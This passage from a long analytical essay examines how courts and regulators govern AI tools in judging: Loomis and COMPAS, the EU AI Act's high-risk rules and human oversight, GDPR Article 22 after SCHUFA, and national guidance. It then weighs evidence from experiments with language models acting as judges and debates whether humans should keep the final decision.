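The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to the report, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12). The judge had weighed the score alongside facts specific to Loomis. Using sex as a factor made the predictions more accurate, and Loomis had not shown that it influenced the sentence.

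The reply about secrecy is the weakest, because checking the inputs to a calculation does not reveal whether the calculation is sound. Loomis could have corrected a wrong number of arrests, but he had no way to show that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court did, however, restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score may help them judge whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor. Judges must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any background report that includes a COMPAS score must list these limits and should give five warnings:

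- The company has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret.
- The score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
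- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The sentencing judge had not seen most of these warnings, since the court wrote them afterwards. The court upheld the sentence because he knew the limits printed in the report, had other reasons for the sentence and gave the score "little or no weight". He had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it.

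That statement may be true, but it came after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people are poor judges of how a number has affected them. Requiring independent reasons doesn't show whether the score affected the sentence either. Suppose a judge thinks the facts would justify anything from four to six years and chooses six rather than four because of a high score. The judge can give good reasons for six years without mentioning the score. This would break the rule against using scores to set severity, but an appeal court could not tell from the reasons.

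Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This distinction is sensible, but only the judge can know which of the two happened. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would at least have given an appeal court some reasoning to review. She also wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get" and criticised her colleagues for refusing to accept a brief from Northpointe when neither side's lawyers could explain how COMPAS worked.

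### Which tools count as high-risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act regulates a court tool according to the purpose intended by its provider, usually the company that developed it. Annex III classes a tool as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. According to Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, AI may support judges, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The recital excludes from the high-risk category tools for purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments.

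A provider can also claim an exemption for a tool that falls within Annex III but poses no significant risk. The tool must meet at least one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a human has already finished, or only preparing for an assessment. A tool can't qualify if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

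Adding a human reviewer does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement can't change what a tool is for. It can only help to show that the tool's task is narrow or preparatory. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk tools, so a provider can't cite it to avoid the other requirements.

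The European Commission has published a table of examples showing how it would classify court tools. The table uses "no" both for tools outside Annex III and for those that qualify for an exemption.

| What the tool does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment's reasoning or decision | Yes |
| Drafts decisions in small claims | Yes |
| Analyses the facts, finds precedents and suggests how they apply | Yes |
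| Recommends whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks | Yes |
| Sorts incoming claims by type of case | No |
| Assigns cases by judges' workload and specialism | No |
| Transcribes a hearing | No |
| Searches the evidence and builds a timeline | No |
| Lists factual questions that a judge's finished draft has not addressed | No |
| Removes names from a judgment | No |

These examples divide preparatory tasks, with drafting and case-specific legal research on one side of the legal boundary and transcripts and timelines on the other. The Commission accepts that an inaccurate transcript may affect someone's fundamental rights but doesn't think this is enough, because the tool's purpose is only to record what people said. The answer could be different if the tool also summarised the transcript or selected the key arguments.

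The Commission's treatment of timelines is harder to defend. It regards a timeline as organising evidence without evaluating it, but software that reconstructs events from a long file has to select which ones to include, a choice the judge would otherwise make while reading. In the burglary case, a timeline that lists the missed hearing but leaves out the hospital letter could do as much harm as a bad summary. Treating timelines differently from summaries also gives companies a reason to market a summary as a chronology.

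Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk tool into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess what the parts do together. A program that only extracts facts from similar claims could be exempt, but if it also finds earlier decisions and suggests text for the new one, the whole system is high-risk.

The exemption for tools that check a judge's finished draft is sensible. The judge has already formed a view, so anchoring is less of a concern, and the tool points out possible omissions without suggesting how to resolve them. The exemption also gives companies a useful incentive to design their products this way, because they face fewer legal duties if they do.

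General chatbots are harder to classify because their makers sell them for almost any purpose. Under the draft guidelines, such a product counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The European Commission also says that an organisation that changes a tool's intended purpose to a high-risk one may take on the provider's duties. This could apply to a court that adapts a general chatbot to draft judgments.

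*Artificial Intelligence and Digitalisation of Judicial Cooperation* lists tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess reoffending as a separate high-risk category. A score for an individual defendant would also normally involve profiling, which rules out the exemption. But the Act applies only to a "machine-based system" that infers how to generate its output, so some of the simplest risk scores could fall outside it. A table of nine factors that a clerk adds up by hand arguably isn't such a system, even if it influences bail as much as a computer program would.

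The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it might well take a different view of timelines.

### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

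This comes closer than the Loomis warnings to meeting the conditions for meaningful human review. The text includes competence and authority, and the duty to make the system understandable partly covers information. The text does not mention time, though a regulator could read it into "support".

Most of Article 14 concerns what the overseer can do. A provider must make it possible for a judge to reject a draft, but the Article does not require anyone to show that judges reject bad ones. Nor does it require anyone to show that judges avoid automation bias. A lenient regulator might accept a notice warning judges not to trust the tool too much, though the evidence suggests that such warnings achieve little on their own.

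A stricter reading would start from the word "effectively". If judges using a tool under normal conditions missed most of the errors planted in its drafts, a regulator could reasonably conclude that people could not oversee it effectively. This reading fits Article 14's purpose of preventing or reducing harm. It would also require review to be of a certain quality, but somebody would still have to decide how many missed errors are too many.

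No court has to comply with these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union published an amending regulation that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III tools. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Tools already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring even unchanged tools into line by 2 August 2030. A court that starts using a drafting assistant in November 2027 could run it for almost three years before Article 14 applied.

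### When a score is itself the decision

European data protection law restricts decisions made without a human in the loop. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards.

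An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each automated decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, makes this harder. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it a negative assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA for the information it held about her, it told her the score and described its method in general terms but, like Northpointe, kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

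The court applied three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and it had to affect the person significantly. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, so the second condition was met. The third depended on what lenders did with the result. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Because the lender drew strongly on the score, the score was itself an automated decision.

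The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. People subject to an Article 22 decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information, and the bank could not, because it didn't have it. Loomis was in a similar position, because the judge could explain the sentence but not how the score was calculated.

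If a judge in a civil case nearly always follows a score, the judge's signature would not be enough to take the process outside Article 22, by the logic of the SCHUFA ruling. Whether the article applies would depend mainly on whether the judge draws strongly on the score, and a high rate of agreement doesn't establish that.

In an invented example, two judges each rule against 95 of every 100 people whom a score marks as high-risk. Without the score, the first judge would have ruled against 93 of them and the second against 60. The first judge mostly reaches the same conclusion independently, while the second changes many decisions because of the score. Their records look identical, so to tell them apart a court would need some cases decided without the score, or a note of what each judge thought before seeing it.

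Dane County's bail trial provides this kind of comparison, although the GDPR does not apply there. Seeing a recommendation for cash bail made commissioners only somewhat more likely to order it, so the score would probably not count as a decision under the GDPR. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in only about 10 per cent of cases. The implied agreement rate of about 90 per cent would not show how often staff would have reached the same view without COMPAS.

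In the SCHUFA ruling, the court also considered what happened after a bad score, without requiring that a good score guarantee a loan. A judge might study low-risk defendants' files carefully but detain almost everyone with a high-risk score. An overall agreement rate could hide this, so a fair test would involve assessing decisions separately for people with unfavourable scores.

Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the ruling rested on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. This makes the rule flexible but uncertain, because the same score could count as a decision in one courtroom and only as information in another, depending on how each judge uses it. A judge who hears both sides and writes individual reasons has a better claim to have made the decision than a bank that rejects applicants below a threshold, provided those reasons are the real ones.

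If a judge's use of a score fell under Article 22, it would be unlawful unless an exception applied. A law authorising it would need safeguards, including the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A court hearing appears to offer all of these already. But these safeguards would offer little protection if the person intervening were the same judge who nearly always follows the score.

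Bail and sentencing mostly fall outside the GDPR, which does not cover authorities that process personal data to prosecute crimes or carry out criminal penalties. Directive 2016/680, often called the Law Enforcement Directive, applies instead. Its Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense for someone in custody. The wording is close enough to Article 22 of the GDPR for a court to apply the SCHUFA reasoning, but that ruling interprets only the GDPR.

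### Rules that name a responsible judge

Guidance on AI for judges in England and Wales centres on personal responsibility. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers judges, their clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. It requires any use of AI to be consistent with protecting the integrity of the administration of justice. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, said the guidance reinforced judges' personal responsibility for "all material produced in their name", according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025).

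In its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of 9 October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promises a "cautious but positive" approach, in which AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making" under strict safeguards and robust testing. The statement is meant to guide senior judges, the courts service (HMCTS) and the Ministry of Justice on matters such as training and pilots. HMCTS (2026) is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation, and also says that AI will not replace judicial decisions.

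Testing could become the most important part of the English approach if it measures, before a court adopts a tool, whether judges catch the tool's errors. A pilot that records only how many minutes a summary saves and whether judges like it would provide little evidence about cases like the hospital letter.

Personal responsibility gives judges a reason to check, but it doesn't give them more time or a better understanding of the file. It also takes effect mainly after someone has found an error. The two American federal judges who withdrew AI-assisted orders accepted responsibility for them only after the defendants' lawyers complained. Interim guidance for the American federal courts holds users accountable for work done with AI. It recommends independent verification and cautions against delegating core judicial functions, but leaves individual courts to develop their own policies.

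A 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court allows AI to assist judges but not to decide for them, and makes judges responsible for their judgments. It also lets users decline the assistance. Courts in Shenzhen have used AI in more than 600,000 cases. The rule makes clear who is responsible for a mistake in any of these cases, but it can't show how many of the files a judge read. Users are also less free to decline assistance if a system such as FaXin reports disagreements to a supervisor.

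India's Kerala High Court has gone further in requiring records. Its 2025 policy for district courts, which bars judges from using AI to reach findings or decide the outcome of a case, also requires courts to record each use of an AI tool, including how a person verified the output. A later reviewer could use the record to compare what the AI produced with what the judge signed. The record's value depends on honest entries, since a judge could mark an output as verified after only a brief look.

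In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case about an autistic child's health care in which the judge had put questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in his judgment. The Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reasoned his way to a decision before consulting the tool. It stressed that AI must not replace human reasoning and that judges should be open about using it and verify what it produces.

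The Constitutional Court had to rely on the judgment and the judge's account to infer that he had decided before consulting ChatGPT. A dated note of his provisional decision would have been better evidence.

UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals include human oversight, transparency and auditability among their principles. The guidelines are not binding, so their influence depends on whether national courts turn them into duties.

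### What an outsider could check

A rule that requires a record gives outsiders more to examine than one that only names the person in charge. The table shows what an appeal court, a party's lawyer or an auditor could verify under each rule if they had access to the relevant records.

| Rule | Demand on the human | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Consider the score with caution and give other reasons | Whether the report contains the warnings and the judge gave other reasons |
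| AI Act, from December 2027 | Be able to understand, question and reject the output | The tool's design and instructions, and the overseers' training and authority |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Avoid letting a score settle the result, unless an exception applies | How often an unfavourable score leads to an unfavourable decision |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Review AI-generated text before using it | The national register and the audits of high-risk systems |
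| Kerala's policy | Verify the output and record how | The record of each use |
| Colombia's T-323 | Reason independently and disclose the use of AI | What the judge disclosed |
| English guidance and statement | Take personal responsibility | Who made the decision |
| China's 2022 opinion | Decide and bear responsibility | Who made the decision |

None of these rules requires a court to publish the share of AI errors its judges catch. Regulators could obtain that figure by asking for it under the AI Act or in Brazil's audits. The SCHUFA test could show that a judge follows a score automatically, but not whether the score was right.

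The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive bar data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. The AI Act likewise forbids its regulators from interfering with judges' work in that capacity. There is a good reason for these limits, since a government agency with the power to question individual rulings could use it to pressure judges. But the limits make it more important for courts to keep records that appeal judges, independent judicial bodies or researchers can examine.

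The man charged with burglary would learn different things depending on where his case was heard. In Wisconsin, a lawyer who received a COMPAS report with his file could correct a wrong arrest count and read the judge's other reasons for the sentence. In England, he would know which judge was responsible, but might not know that AI had summarised his file, since judges there don't generally have to describe their preparatory work. In the European Union, once the AI Act's new duties apply, a court would have to tell him if it had used a high-risk tool to help decide his case, but not if the tool had only built the timeline that left out his hospital letter.

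## Should a human keep the final decision if AI decides more accurately?

Greater accuracy would be a good reason to let AI decide small disputes that a court can easily reopen, but a much weaker reason to let it send people to prison. So far, researchers have found AI better than judges at two tasks narrower than deciding a whole case: predicting which defendants will miss court and applying a stated rule to agreed facts. Some arguments for keeping a human decider would hold even if AI made fewer mistakes in every kind of case.

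### What "more accurately" means

Researchers can check a bail prediction by seeing whether the released defendant comes to court, but they usually have no such check on a verdict. In October 2025, the University of North Carolina held a mock trial based on a real robbery case in which the judge had found a teenager guilty. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) reports that the three AI jurors, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, unanimously acquitted. Their disagreement with the judge doesn't by itself show which verdict was correct.

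Developers sometimes avoid this problem by counting how often a system agrees with a court's rulings. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* describes a system that predicts with 79 per cent accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. No system can be more accurate than the court on that measure, because every disagreement is counted as the system's error, even when the court was wrong.

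The risk scores that American courts use before trial have AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Even at 0.73, if one of two defendants goes on to reoffend or miss court and the other doesn't, the tool gives the wrong one the higher score about 27 times in 100. For sentencing tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Few of those studies report calibration, which is whether, for example, about 10 of every 100 people given a 10 per cent risk actually reoffend. A tool can rank people well and still overstate everybody's risk, which would put too many people above any fixed cut-off for detention.

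There may be a limit to how much these figures can improve. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families to find out why both experts and algorithms often predict life outcomes poorly. If a defendant's future depends largely on events that have yet to happen, such as losing a job or meeting someone, even a better algorithm won't find those events in the defendant's file.

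An accurate tool can also spread its mistakes unevenly. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60 per cent of those flagged in each group would reoffend, so a flag is equally reliable for both. But the tool has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (40 per cent), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10 per cent). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that a tool can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once unless the groups reoffend at the same rate. The same constraint applies to judges, so this is no reason to prefer them. But somebody still has to choose which inequality to accept, even if the tool makes fewer errors overall.

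### Predicting who will miss court

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges is a 2018 study of New York cases by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a program on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. The study counted mainly missed court dates as crime. The program could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more crime.

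Judges had jailed some of the people the program would have released, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the researchers made use of the courts' random assignment of cases to judges who differed in strictness. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70, the lenient judge's 20 extra releases show roughly how 20 of the 30 people jailed by the strict judge would have behaved. For people like the 10 whom even the lenient judge jails, the researchers had to try different assumptions about what the judge had noticed that the record did not contain.

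The gains are therefore estimates from a simulation, but the findings about the judges are harder to dismiss. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. A second program, trained only to copy the judges' decisions, did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits without their day-to-day inconsistency.

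Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with fewer assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges "make systematic prediction mistakes", according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing all their decisions would have done so depends on how bad one thinks each kind of error is. That supports a much smaller role for AI than the 41.9 per cent figure does.

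The result also depends on the tool. In Wisconsin's bail trial, always following the Public Safety Assessment would have led to more needless cash bail than leaving the decision to commissioners. People's performance varies with their circumstances too. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found that laypeople matched an algorithm's accuracy when, as in an earlier experiment, they were told after each prediction whether they had been right. Without such immediate feedback, which judges also lack, the algorithm was much more accurate.

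### Language models as judges

Language models can do more of a judge's work because they can read both sides' arguments and write a ruling. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal against a war crimes conviction that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. The materials varied in whether an earlier ruling supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and in whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, which should not have affected the legal question.

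GPT-4o tended to follow the earlier ruling, and its answers did not change detectably with how sympathetic the defendant was. The students answered similarly. The judges were swayed by sympathy and showed no sign of following the earlier ruling. When the defendant was sympathetic and the earlier ruling supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 attempts, compared with about 40 per cent of the judges.

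*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) later found a starker result using a car accident case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had earlier put to 61 federal judges. A passenger is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge must decide whether to apply Nebraska law, which gives her the full amount, or Kansas law, which caps such damages at $250,000. In the Wyoming version, the judge must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the South Dakota version, the judge must apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to mean the state where both people lived.

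GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 attempts, while the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. Other models varied widely:

| Decision-maker | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Much of GPT-5's lead over the judges comes from a question on which competent judges could disagree. Judging from the percentages for each version of the case, only 13 of the 61 judges were given the clear Wyoming rule, and 10 of them followed it. The other 48 were given the South Dakota standard, and 22 of them chose the expected state. Posner and Saran doubt that this standard has only one permissible answer, because judges applying it must also consider where the injury and the careless driving took place. One judge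 who chose Kansas pointed out that the accident, the car rental and all the medical treatment had taken place there. GPT-5 also did better on the clear rule, but 13 judges are too few to show by how much.

The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks. All 200 of GPT-5's attempts were at eight versions of one dispute, so they show that it was consistent on this problem but not that it would get 200 different cases right. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and may well do better, but an experiment with a single dispute can't establish that either.

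### Is strict rule-following better judging?

The judges seem to have had a reason for some of their departures from the law. The law, as the experiment defined it, called for the cap on damages in 46 per cent of their cases, but they applied it in only 31 per cent. They may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages. Legal scholars use the term "formalist" for a judge who follows the rules whatever the consequences. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality and policy, and some realists think this improves the law.

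In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran offer an argument on the realists' side that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it decided like the law students, and nobody thinks law students make better judges than experienced professionals. This assumes that the judges differed from the students because they were wiser, but some of the difference looks more like error. About one judge in ten reached a result that contradicted their own written reasons, and judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the earlier ruling pointed towards reversal.

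The history of damages caps is better evidence for the realists. Fourteen American state supreme courts have struck down such caps, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. A judge who resisted the cap in 2018 was uneasy about a law that was soon struck down. Even if every court had applied the cap as reliably as GPT-5, someone would still have had to notice that it was unfair.

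But it was not the job of the judges in the car accident case to decide whether the cap was valid. If some of them quietly avoided it by choosing another state's law, one passenger received $500,000 more than another with the same injuries because she had a different judge. Most of their written opinions did not mention the cap's effect. When a judge openly calls a rule unjust, the losing side can appeal against that reasoning and lawmakers can respond to it. That is a good reason for humans to keep the power to question rules, but it doesn't justify judges quietly avoiding them.

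A court that adopts an AI judge would also choose a judicial philosophy, perhaps without realising it. GPT-4o and two Llama models showed some of the judges' reluctance to apply the cap, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed none. Instructions may not change a model's philosophy. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take a realist approach to the war crimes appeal, it still upheld the conviction and added moral and practical reasons for doing so.

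### AI judges and good advocates

Rule-following matters less when the law gives no clear answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 AI set-ups as judges on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Each AI judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different models. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered.

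On average, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the AI judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and more than 90 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials.

The low end of that last range may be mostly ordinary variation. The steadiest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave its usual answer about nine times in ten when it received no arguments, so two identical requests would sometimes produce different winners. The high end, from a small model with minimal reasoning, is alarming whatever the cause.

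A judge should be open to persuasion, and a stronger advocate may have better arguments. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence for this, as advocates did slightly better in all eight comparisons when they had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least convincing advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are an unreliable standard, but the AI judges may have been responding to something that lawyers do not value.

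In *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle told Legal Futures that we cannot treat AI models as "objective analysts of law or facts". The experiment supports that conclusion, but it included no human judges, who are presumably also swayed by good advocates, so we can't tell from it whether AI would make the quality of a party's lawyer matter more or less. A tenant who relied on an old chatbot might lose to a landlord with the newest one. But giving both of them the same strong AI advocate would cost far less than giving both a good barrister.

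### Someone must answer for the decision

If a judge wrongly jails a man, the man knows who made the decision, and an appeal court can examine the judge's reasons. Software can't lose office or feel responsible. For these reasons, many rules name a judge as the person responsible for the decision.

However, a person can be accountable for a decision they didn't make. A chief justice could take responsibility for an AI court, publish its error rate, compensate people it had wronged and shut it down if it performed badly. This might give litigants more accountability than they have now, since American judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings. A judge who signs AI drafts without time to check them is accountable formally but not in practice.

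A chief justice who answers for 100,000 rulings can't explain to one man why he is in jail. An AI system can produce an explanation, but that explanation may not describe how the system reached the result. Human explanations have the same weakness. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy affected the judges' decisions, yet none of them mentioned it. The need for someone to answer for rulings is therefore a strong argument for giving a person authority over the system and the power to reopen individual cases, but it doesn't require that person to make every initial decision.

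### Judgment by someone who could stand in your place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment even if machines become more accurate. They argue that people who judge others in a democracy should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts someone of burglary could one day be the defendant, so the verdict is something that equals impose on one another, and the juror has a reason to imagine being in the defendant's place. An AI system faces no such risk when it applies a harsh rule, so on this view courts will be ready for AI judges when AI systems can also be defendants.

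The argument suits juries better than professional judges, who are unlikely to face eviction or a burglary charge themselves. The people on trial would also bear the harm of keeping less accurate human judges. If human judges wrongly jailed 10 people in every 100 and an AI system wrongly jailed 5, keeping the human judges would wrongly jail 5 more people in every 100 to preserve an equality they might gladly give up.

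Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a general right to a human decision can't be justified by accuracy, by a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, or by harm to others. He proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. For a defendant whose main complaint is that the score is wrong, this right would be more useful than a judge who can't see how the machine works. It would offer less to someone who objects to being judged by a machine at all, however accurate it is.

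Defendants could perhaps choose for themselves whether a human or an AI decides their case. If the right to a human judge belongs to defendants, they should be able to give it up, as they do when they opt in to England's automatic online convictions. But a defendant in custody is hardly choosing freely if the AI can decide the same day and a human hearing is three weeks away. The choice is fair only if the human hearing comes soon enough to be a real alternative.

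### Mercy and new kinds of case

The retired British Supreme Court justice Lord Sumption thinks that judging requires empathy with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies". In a June 2026 article, summarised in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he welcomes AI for managing large volumes of documents but argues that moral and emotional responses are part of a judge's work. Rules can't cover every situation, and a decision-maker who always applies rules as written will sometimes do something cruel or absurd. Posner and Saran make a related point about the New York bail study. The law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee, but many also considered public safety, which may have kept an incomplete law acceptable to the public.

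Judges who are free to show mercy can also withhold it unfairly. In Virginia, judges who departed from a sentencing score tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. In the war crimes experiment, the sympathetic defendant was a Croat who regretted the war, and the unsympathetic one was a Serb who mocked the tribunal. Because the researchers changed nationality and remorse together, they can't tell which one the judges were responding to.

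In criminal cases, a court could preserve much of judges' mercy while limiting their prejudice by letting them reduce an AI system's sentence but never increase it. Judges might still show more mercy to some groups than others, so the court would need to audit the reductions. This wouldn't work in a civil case, where leniency toward one side harms the other. Sparing the driver in the car accident case would have taken up to $500,000 from the woman he injured.

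Cases that no existing rule covers are a more lasting reason for human control, because whoever decides them has to make some law. In a democracy, people want a say in who does that. They can influence the appointment of judges and argue with their decisions. A model's developer chooses its training with no such process, so even if an AI ruled excellently on a new question, it would still be unclear who had given the developer the authority to shape the law.

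### Public acceptance

Sumption also predicts that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a human. This fits experiments in which people rated human judges as fairer than algorithms. In the same research, however, people rated an algorithm that held a hearing and decided in an understandable way as fair as a human judge who did neither.

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh suggests that good opinions could persuade people to accept AI judges. He imagines an AI program whose written opinions regularly beat those of human judges in competitions. If the program were also secure against hacking, he argues, we should in principle accept it as a judge, however it reached its results. He reasons that we can't observe how human judges think either, and mostly evaluate them by their opinions.

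This test is reasonable for questions of law, where everything that matters can appear in the opinion and experts can check it. It works less well for questions of fact. An opinion in favor of detaining the man charged with burglary could be well argued and still leave out the hospital letter, and a reader who had not seen the file would have no reason to object.

Public acceptance is also an awkward reason to keep the less accurate decision-maker. Courts need people to obey their rulings, and a system that half the country refused to recognise would fail even if it were accurate. But if letting AI decide reduced public confidence only slightly, and human judges jailed more people by mistake, keeping human judges would mean wrongly jailing those extra people to reassure everyone else. Public attitudes can also change, so the need for acceptance may justify waiting, testing and publishing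 results more than a permanent rule that humans make the final decision.

### AI decides first, with a human appeal

Posner and Saran suggest in *Judge AI* that AI might one day settle some low-stakes disputes by applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. How well this would work depends on who asks for the review.

In an invented example of 1,000 small claims, 500 losing parties can afford to appeal and 500 cannot. Human judges get 8 per cent of the cases wrong, and their rulings are final. Under a new system, AI decides each case and the loser may appeal to a judge. Among losers who can afford to appeal, 60 per cent of those who receive a wrong ruling do so, and the judge corrects 80 per cent of the errors appealed.

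| Who decides | Errors left: can appeal | Errors left: cannot appeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge, 8% wrong | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| AI, 5% wrong, then appeal | 13 | 25 | 38 |
| AI, 10% wrong, then appeal | 26 | 50 | 76 |

If the AI system is more accurate than the judges, there are fewer errors both for people who can afford to appeal and for people who can't, though those who can't have about twice as many errors as those who can. If the system is slightly less accurate than the judges, total errors still fall, but only because appeals correct errors for people who can afford them. Everyone else is worse off than before. Because many people never get a second ruling, a court that introduced AI-first decisions should compare the AI system's accuracy with the judges' without counting corrections made on appeal.

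Free appeals would help, but not everyone would use them. Most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never respond, and someone who didn't answer the original claim is unlikely to appeal the ruling. A human could review the ruling whenever a defendant loses without taking part, even if no one appeals.

The value of a quick decision also depends on which side of the case someone is on. A tenant who is owed a £900 deposit and faces a two-year wait may be much better off with an AI ruling next week, even if it is a little less reliable than a judge's. A company that has bought thousands of old debts would also benefit from speed, but the people it sues might lose money before they understand the first letter. The court could reduce this risk by delaying payment until the time for an appeal has passed.

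An appeal is a poor remedy for detention because a man who wrongly spends four days in jail may lose his job before a judge reaches his case. A court could instead let AI release people but never detain them. Low-risk defendants would go home without waiting for a hearing, and everyone else would see a judge. The judge might then assume that anyone the system hadn't released must be dangerous, which would hurt the people who need a careful hearing. Also sending the judge some randomly chosen defendants whom the system would have released might weaken that assumption, but they would have to wait for a hearing.

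### A judge decides first, and AI flags outliers

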